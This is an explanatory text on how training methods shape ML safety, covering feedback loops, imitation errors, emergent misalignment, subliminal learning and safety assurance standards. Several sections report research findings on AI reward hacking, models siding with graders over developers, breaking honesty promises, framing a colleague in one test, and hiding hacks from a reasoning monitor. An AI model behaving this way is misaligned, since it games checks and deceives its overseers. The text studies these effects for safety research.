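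Adding a second layer of selection changed the result. In population-based training, developers train many copies of a model at once and regularly replace the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. A model that has made its own task easier scores well at the next comparison and is more likely to be copied. With large populations, models trained this way often learned to make their task easier, although the loss and the task setup were the same as before. A company that tries several recommenders for a month each and keeps the most accurate one selects in a similar way.

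Training a system to care only about immediate reward isn't a complete safeguard. In a second test, an RL agent could accept a lower immediate reward to benefit its future self (cooperate) or take an immediate gain (defect). Future rewards were set to count for nothing, so it should always have defected. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefits of earlier cooperation, which it attributed to its current choice.

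Krueger and colleagues address this by rotating the models among separate copies of the environment. If a model makes its surroundings easier to predict, the next model placed there benefits, so selection no longer favours the model that made the change. Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both simple tests, though with small populations and frequent selection, some models still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

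On a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Readers of most types stopped coming, usually until only one type was left. The researchers had built these reactions into the simulation, so the results don't show how real readers behave.

The safest approach is to score each prediction only on its own error and to avoid choosing between models by their results on users they have already influenced. Training on a fixed archive also hides the incentive, but Krueger and colleagues warn that this protection can disappear when someone changes the training method without knowing about it. Even with these measures, a recommender can still change its users by accident.

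### Copying an expert

Developers can avoid much of the danger of exploration by training a system to copy an expert. This is supervised learning, with situations as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. But once the system acts in the expert's place, its actions help determine which situations it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the system's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

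Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations that the expert would reach. Until its first error, it is in exactly those situations, so the chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which makes $T - t + 1$ mistakes in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

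$$\text{expected mistakes} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \epsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the difference from a classifier that labels unrelated inputs is large:

| Steps | Classifier's expected mistakes | Copy that never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the classifier's mistakes but nearly quadruples the copy's. Mistakes grow more slowly in many real tasks because they can be corrected. For example, a driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane usually steers back. But the copy may not have learned to steer back, because a good driver's recordings contain few examples of it.

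Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply the missing examples with a method called DAgger. The copy acts, the expert labels each situation the copy reached with the correct action, and the developers add those labels to the training data and repeat. The extra loss then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the extra loss again grows with $T^2$. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. On a real road, letting a partly trained copy drive would be unsafe exploration unless the expert could take the wheel in time.

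A later result is more favorable to plain copying. The squared bound assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as tasks get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so this chance need not rise with the length of the task. If the copy departs from the expert in 1 run in 100, its expected number of mistakes is at most $0.01T$, which grows linearly with $T$.

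The proof requires a loss that penalises confident errors heavily, a family of models that can represent the expert's behaviour, and a single policy used at every step. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary at random, the dependence on the square of the task's length can return. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copied policies worse relative to the total reward available. Foster and colleagues still expect that copying is sometimes unstable in practice and that consulting the expert during training sometimes helps.

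### Training on model output

Generative models can enter a feedback loop when their output goes onto the web and developers collect it as training data for the next model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, reported that models degrade over successive rounds of this training, an effect called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

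Training each model on the previous model's output can erase rare cases. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 real scans, one of which shows a rare disease. It trains an image generator on them, produces 1,000 artificial scans, trains the next generator on those alone, and so on. Even if every generator copies the proportions of its training data perfectly, the first artificial set has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of the disease. If it contains none, later generators can't produce any either. Real generators also make errors, which the next generator learns as if they were correct.

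The hospital could avoid this loop by keeping its original scans. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that the alarming results came from replacing the old data in every round, and finds that collapse does not occur when developers add artificial data to the real data and train on both. This test is more realistic because a large developer is unlikely to discard all its real data. However, developers who collect new text from the web may not know which of it came from models.

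Even without collapse, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on the accumulated mixture can be worse than one trained on the real data alone, because artificial data eventually make up most of the mixture. Other researchers therefore add fresh real data in each round or limit the artificial share. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* identifies at least four different effects in the literature, from errors that grow without limit to output that loses its variety. To use any of these remedies, a developer has to record which data came from people and which from models before mixing them.

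## One language model trained by prediction, imitation and reward

Current language models go through all three kinds of learning in turn, so researchers can take copies of one model, change a single stage of training and compare the results.

### Three stages

Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The developer begins with pretraining, the unsupervised stage in which the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers, perhaps 6,000 replies written by doctors. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores them.

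Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set out the losses of the last two stages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that answer. In SFT the answers come from an outside source, $\pi_\beta$. In RL they come from the model, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same question. If the model writes four answers and only one is right, the right one might have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

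Each stage can introduce its own faults. Pretraining can teach a model false statements and the ability to write like any character in the text, including the villains. SFT trains the model to copy whatever the examples contain, including anything the developer didn't notice. RL can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries occasionally, but this includes exploits that nobody demonstrated.

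A comparison by Google DeepMind suggests that the first two stages matter most for safety in its Gemini models. Researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual SFT, then tested them against the finished models. The scores were very similar on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task with an opportunity to cheat. The researchers caution that results may differ for other model families or later Gemini models.

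### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that SFT on a narrow fault can change a model's behaviour far outside the training topic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The result with teaching material suggests that the model learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as from the code itself.

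Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same areas did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is also harder for people checking the data to spot.

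Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. This suggests that the fine-tuning does not cause misalignment simply by erasing safety training. They also produced the effect with RL, by training o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Since a reward contains much less information than a written example, they infer that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour for training to draw on.

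### Why the fault spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. Strengthening the most influential one, which corresponded to a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

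Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learns the character during pretraining, and either SFT or RL can bring it out.

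The misalignment also depends on the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, observed that it appeared late, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early avoided it and kept an average of 93 percent of task performance. Early stopping was less reliable in medical fine-tuning, where it prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases.

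The explanation is still disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that work on personas relies on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accepts that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, but reports that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also notes that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

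The hospital's 6,000 replies are probably less dangerous than these datasets, in which nearly every answer was deliberately bad. With ordinary human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The fault was also easy to reverse. Training on 200 harmless examples removed it from a model that had been trained on insecure code. But finding the fault requires asking questions outside the training topic, and a developer who had fine-tuned a model on code might test only its code.

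### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Inspecting the examples doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

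1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining 10,000 or so answers by ordinary SFT, without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

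Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Later researchers proposed two explanations. One is that some tokens are entangled, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. The other is that the effect comes from the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits. Hiding those digits from the student during training eliminated the effect.

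Nief and colleagues argue that the cause is a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA. Instead of adjusting a whole table of weights $W_0$, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. The rank $r$, which is the width of $B$ and the height of $A$, limits how complicated the change can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000. The transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent with full fine-tuning. This would make sense if a model with limited room for change can match the teacher's digits only by also adopting some of the teacher's preferences.

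The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and its training prompts began with a line calling it ChatGPT. When the test prompts began with the same line, 97.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9 percent when the line called it Qwen.

Subliminal learning may still be a practical problem, even though these results make it look fragile. Many developers use LoRA, and a deployed chatbot often keeps the opening prompt it was trained with. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check their explanation on the GPT models. A hospital that trains its chatbot on another model's answers should test the finished chatbot for unwanted traits, because a filter on the answers may find nothing wrong.

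### When cheating in training spreads

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can spread in a similar way. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in their prompts or by training them on artificial documents that described the cheats. They then trained the models by RL on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

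Anthropic used its own models and training tasks, which outsiders can't inspect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. As a control, they ran the same RL with the cheats disabled. For models that learned about the cheats from about 70,000 documents, the results were:

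| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the one test in which a model could frame a colleague. The larger Olmo was clearly worse than its control. The smaller one had higher scores, but its control had also become more misaligned, so the effect of cheating is less certain. Two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat from the documents.

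RL may not be the only cause of the misalignment. In two of the four models, the documents raised the misalignment score before any RL, which Anthropic had not seen in its own experiment. Wang and colleagues also tested reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Cheating can evidently spread beyond the tasks where it was rewarded, but how far depends on the model and on the text about cheating in its training data.

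### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn a more general strategy from RL: working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because in most training tasks the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

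They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on matched sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{developers want } f)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the two parties opposite wishes is essential. In early trials with only one party, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the test couldn't show whom they were trying to please.

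The researchers applied this to checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in one RL run for OpenAI's o3. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Results of comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

They then raised the stakes with a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

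| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early checkpoint, and 68 times as high for the late one. The 9 percent figure therefore offers little reassurance, because that honesty depended on what the model predicted would earn reward.

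This run had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single run, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. But a separate test found a similar effect in the open model gpt-oss-120b, where training to reward-hack raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The usual fix for a model that has learned a proxy is more varied training, as when researchers moved the coin around in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues doubt it would work here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full reward in every new environment. Developers can also tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it no longer means defying them. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles the harmless version of the insecure-code experiment. Højmark and colleagues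 call it a partial remedy that can still generalise badly.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which the training signal also reached this reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning.

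*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the report in which signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have reported an improvement. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the two measures count roughly the same events, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

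In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Reasoning can become misleading even without such a penalty. Golechha and colleagues found that some models worked on an honest solution in their reasoning and then cheated anyway. This was more common when training strongly penalised moving away from the starting model, which is a standard defence against reward hacking.

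### Does imitation memorise and reward generalise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of fine-tuning directly. Both started from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. In one task, the model had to make 24 from the values of four playing cards using arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, using compass directions during training and "left" and "right" in the test.

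| Test with the changed rule | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are success rates, and the direction figures are the share of correct steps. "Read the rule in the prompt" and "a king is always 10" fit the training tasks equally well, as the shadow and the marker did in the X-ray archive. Neither RL nor SFT had training examples where the two rules gave different answers, but RL moved the model towards reading the rule, while SFT moved it towards always counting a king as 10.

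The paper's results don't fully support the slogan in its title. RL failed completely when the researchers skipped the initial SFT, because the model gave rambling answers that the grader couldn't score. RL also couldn't repair a model after too much SFT. The gain from RL also depended on how many times the model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. With ten rounds of checking, its score on the card task with the changed rule rose by 5.99 percentage points, but with one round it rose by only 0.48.

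The two methods also learned from different data, and later work suggests that this matters a great deal. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that plain SFT can match or beat RL on new variants when its examples are suitable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when SFT has enough data from a suitable source. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that the training settings and the starting model's ability also matter. If the hospital's chatbot is trained to copy 6,000 replies written under one set of guidelines, it may keep following those guidelines after they change. Training it on replies written under several sets would better test whether SFT itself is at fault.

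### What new training erases

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing skills, including its habit of refusing harmful requests. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT and RL to train dozens of versions of the same starting model on the same questions, with different settings. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with RL kept their older skills almost intact, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial part of them. The language tasks were mathematics, science questions and software tool use, all with a 3-billion-parameter model. A robot task gave the same result.

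Their explanation starts from the fact that a task often has many right answers. In a toy version, a network sees a handwritten digit and only has to name some even digit if the digit is even. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network says "4" with probability 50 percent, "8" with 10 percent and an odd digit with 40 percent. RL rewards both even answers, so it can keep their proportions and end at 83 and 17 percent. If the SFT labels happen to call every even digit "8", the network has to give up its preferred answer. The distance of the new policy $q$ from the old policy $p$ is

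$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

which is $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$ for RL and $\log(1/0.1) = 2.3$ for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the proportions gives the smallest distance of any policy that always succeeds.

In the experiments, forgetting closely tracked this kind of distance, whichever method had produced it. The best predictor was the same measure with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, which accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71 percent in the language models. SFT on the labels that required the smallest change caused even less forgetting than RL. So the advantage of RL came from training on the model's own answers, which are never far from what it already does.

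Newer results complicate this account:

- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that SFT learns faster and disrupts more of the network's internal circuits, but that the distance between policies doesn't fully predict forgetting.
- *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares two ways of imitating a teacher model, one on the student's own answers and one on outside answers. At the same learning rate (the size of each training step), outside answers caused less forgetting in nearly every comparison. The learning rate itself mattered more than the source of the answers.
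- *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that staying close to the old policy on the new task protects old skills only if the two tasks involve similar inputs. A chatbot that trains on booking appointments could change little on bookings and still get worse at questions about chest pain.
- *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why even correct examples can do damage. They also teach a style, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

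A developer can reduce the problem by mixing old examples into the new ones. In the simplified model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually erases the old behaviour, while SFT with 20 percent old data keeps 20 percent of it. The hospital should repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, whichever method it uses.

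### Would a pure predictor be safer?

If reward teaches a model to please its grader, one response is to build powerful systems without reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue for a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own in the world. Its training objective would not depend on its effects on the world, so it would have no incentive to influence the events it predicts. It could also be used to research how to build more capable AI safely.

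Two results support the idea. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, models with ordinary supervised training almost never learned to make their own future easier to predict, although some did when developers selected among many copies. In the o3 run, the model increasingly sided with the grader as RL continued. Neither experiment tested a system like the one Bengio and colleagues propose.

A predictor can still influence the world if people act on its answers, as the lender did when it raised interest rates in response to forecasts of default. Sometimes either of two opposite forecasts would come true. If savers trust the predictor, they withdraw their money when it forecasts that their bank will fail and leave it there when it forecasts that the bank will survive. Training for accuracy doesn't determine which forecast the predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting the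 predictor to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For the lender, it would then forecast a default rate of 4 percent instead of 8. But the lender also needs to know what will happen once it acts, which the counterfactual forecast doesn't cover.

Prediction also doesn't guarantee harmless output, because a good predictor of text can imitate a harmful author. The villains that Vetter and colleagues traced to web documents came from pretraining, before the model received any reward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that descriptions of AI in the training text affect how well a model behaves later, and that adding artificial stories of well-behaved AI systems improves its behavior. A defender of the Scientist AI can reply that it should judge whether statements are true instead of continuing them in their authors' style. That would remove the reason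 to imitate a villain, but ordinary pretraining doesn't train a model to do this.

The hardest objection to answer by changing the training is that a short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, asks how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carries out the best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{situation}, a)$$

Repeating this after every step produces a policy, although the predictor never received a reward. The search also favours any action that the predictor overrates, just as an RL policy favours actions that a flawed reward model overrates. Doctors who read the predictions and decide for themselves can reject an absurd treatment, but if software orders the treatment automatically, the hospital needs the same limits on actions as it would for a system trained by RL.

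## How safety standards treat each kind of learning

Regulators and hospital managers usually have to decide whether a system is safe enough before it has a long record of use, so they rely on the developer's evidence. Standards set out what that evidence should contain. Most standards for learned systems started with supervised learning, so developers of unsupervised and RL systems have had less guidance.

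### What an assurance case has to show

An assurance case breaks one large claim, such as "this tool is safe enough for this hospital", into smaller claims. The developer gives evidence for each smaller claim and explains why the evidence supports it. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example. Under UL 4600, developers document their design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards in this way.

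For the hospital's X-ray classifier, the smaller claims might be:

- The classifier misses at most 1 in 100 patients with pneumonia.
- The test scans resemble those of the hospital's own patients.
- A radiologist reads every scan before the patient goes home.
- Someone checks a sample of results each week and can switch the tool off.

Each claim depends on the others. A low miss rate on adult scans is no evidence about children, and a miss rate that is acceptable with a second reading may be unacceptable without one. The company seeking approval normally writes the case, so it has a reason to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The National Academies therefore recommend that a separate team set its own data requirements and run the final tests.

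### How much a clean test proves

The National Academies note that mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour don't scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent test cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

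$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 300 cases with no failures therefore supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, and supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. The strictest safety standards can require fewer than one failure in a billion, which would take three billion cases to test, or 95 years at one case a second.

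Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards $n$. To show that the classifier misses at most 1 in 100 patients with pneumonia, the hospital needs 300 scans of patients who have it. If 2 percent of patients have pneumonia, the hospital must collect scans from about 15,000 people. The rule also works for the anomaly detector, once doctors have confirmed the diagnoses. If the detector found the tumours in all of 50 scans, the hospital could rule out only miss rates above about 6 percent.

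A good system can easily fail such a test. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a system that fails once in 20,000 fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. A developer who plans from the start to allow one failure needs about 47,000 cases. The developer also cannot fix a failure and run the same cases again, because the repair has fitted the system to those cases.

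### Why steps don't count as cases

The calculation assumes that each case is drawn independently from the conditions the system will meet. The steps of an RL policy are not independent, because each step starts where the last one ended. The simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues tested has enough energy for 250 steps, so 120 full-length missions produce 30,000 steps. But a vehicle that starts far from the obstacle may spend all 250 steps in places where a crash is very unlikely. If the tester counts missions instead, 120 without a crash support only the claim that at most 2.5 percent of missions would end in one.

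Supervised tests can also have this problem. Neighbouring frames of film show almost the same scene, so 30,000 frames from 20 drives are not 30,000 independent pictures. The tester can solve this by choosing frames from many different drives. Choosing scattered steps doesn't help with an RL policy, because the policy's earlier actions determine which situations come up later. The tester has to run whole missions from independently chosen starting points, and has to use the finished policy, since further training may send the vehicle along different routes.

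### Six stages, from datasets to plans

Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method published in 2021, takes developers through six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the written argument. If a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. The method was written for supervised learning, and Imrie and colleagues adapted it as AMLAS-RL:

| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
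|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out what the component must do to keep the system safe | The same |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into limits on the model's errors | Set limits on whole sequences of actions |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect datasets | Write plans for training, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train models and choose one | Also record the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Check the model independently | Follow the verification plan and look beyond the reward |
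| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log the model's errors | Log the sequences that led to errors |

In stage 2, a developer of an object detector can set separate limits for missed objects and false alarms. A policy's individual actions are hard to label safe or unsafe because their effects depend on what follows. The limits for a policy therefore resemble those for the whole system, especially if the policy controls everything the system does. If a policy only steers a car and other software brakes, other components have to meet more of the safety requirements.

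Stage 3 differs the most between AMLAS and AMLAS-RL. Under AMLAS, developers check whether data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For example, they might require three experts to check each image of a skin lesion, or require a security camera's training set to include images from both day and night. Under AMLAS-RL, they apply the same criteria to the source of the training situations, usually a simulator. Its sensor readings have to match those of the real machine, and training has to return to important situations often enough.

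The simulator thus becomes part of the safety evidence. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes an agent that trains in simulated airspace and tells aircraft to turn, climb or descend. The simulator predicts their paths using data from more than 20 million real flights. An assurance case would still need evidence that the predictions are accurate when the agent gives instructions that human controllers rarely give, because the flight data contain few examples of the resulting paths.

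The stages don't separate as neatly in RL. Developers design the reward in stage 4, but it affects which situations the agent explores, and therefore the data they planned in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work.

### What the vehicle's tests established

The delivery vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60 percent of missions, spend at most 20 steps per mission in unsafe zones, and crash on at most 10 percent of missions. The 20-step limit came from a hazard study, which found that longer exposure could damage the goods. The crash limit also protected people, because staff who recover a damaged vehicle are at risk.

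Because the vehicle missed the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle, Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. Even the results from random starts are weaker evidence than they look:

- The vehicle reached its goal on 304 of 500 missions, or 60.8 percent. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 percent would do at least as well about one time in nine, so the test doesn't establish 60 percent.
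- The average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones would be the same if 70 percent of missions had 5 such steps and 30 percent had 40, twice the limit.
- It hit the obstacle on 27 missions, or 5.4 percent, which is good evidence that the rate is below 10 percent.

Even the collision result is uncertain near the obstacle. The vehicle crashed on 19 of 250 missions, or 7.6 percent, but a vehicle with a true crash rate of 10 percent would have 19 or fewer crashes in 250 missions about 12 percent of the time.

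The verification team also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, which a program then checked against the requirements. The model records the vehicle's energy, its distance from the obstacle and unsafe zones, and whether it has arrived or crashed. It leaves out direction, so it represents a vehicle heading for the obstacle the same way as one driving away from it at the same distance. The printed formulas also swap the codes for arriving and crashing, so taken literally they require a crash on at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results aren't swapped, so this is probably an error in the text, but it shows why someone has to check the formal requirements as well as the model.

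In Stage 6, the team can find problems that none of the three requirements covers. Imrie and colleagues imagine that the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could still arrive on time and avoid the obstacle, but reversing might be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. The team would need to watch the whole delivery, including the work before and after the drive.

### How European aviation admitted each kind

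The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended its guidance to one kind of learning at a time. It began with concept papers, which are not binding but tell developers what evidence the agency expects. The first, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, appeared in December 2021. It covered only supervised models that assist people and that developers froze before approval.

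The second paper, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, added systems that can act under a person's full oversight. AINonline (2024) reported its release in March 2024. The guidance covers supervised learning in more depth, gives a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning and leaves RL to a later update. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns, and for showing that the model works on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

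EASA based its limits on both the kind of learning and the severity of a failure. Aircraft engineers give each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where its effects would be minor. EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It said the limit was stricter for unsupervised learning because methods for meeting some objectives, including those for bounding a model's error on new data, were less mature.

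EASA then began to turn the guidance into rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this work, bases the rules on the second paper. The first proposal, in November 2025, therefore covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not RL. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

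EASA (2026) first covered RL in its third concept paper, a proposal open for comment until 12 August. The paper also adds systems that act with a person supervising remotely, or with nobody present. A remote supervisor who steps in only after an alert faces the same delays as an inattentive driver.

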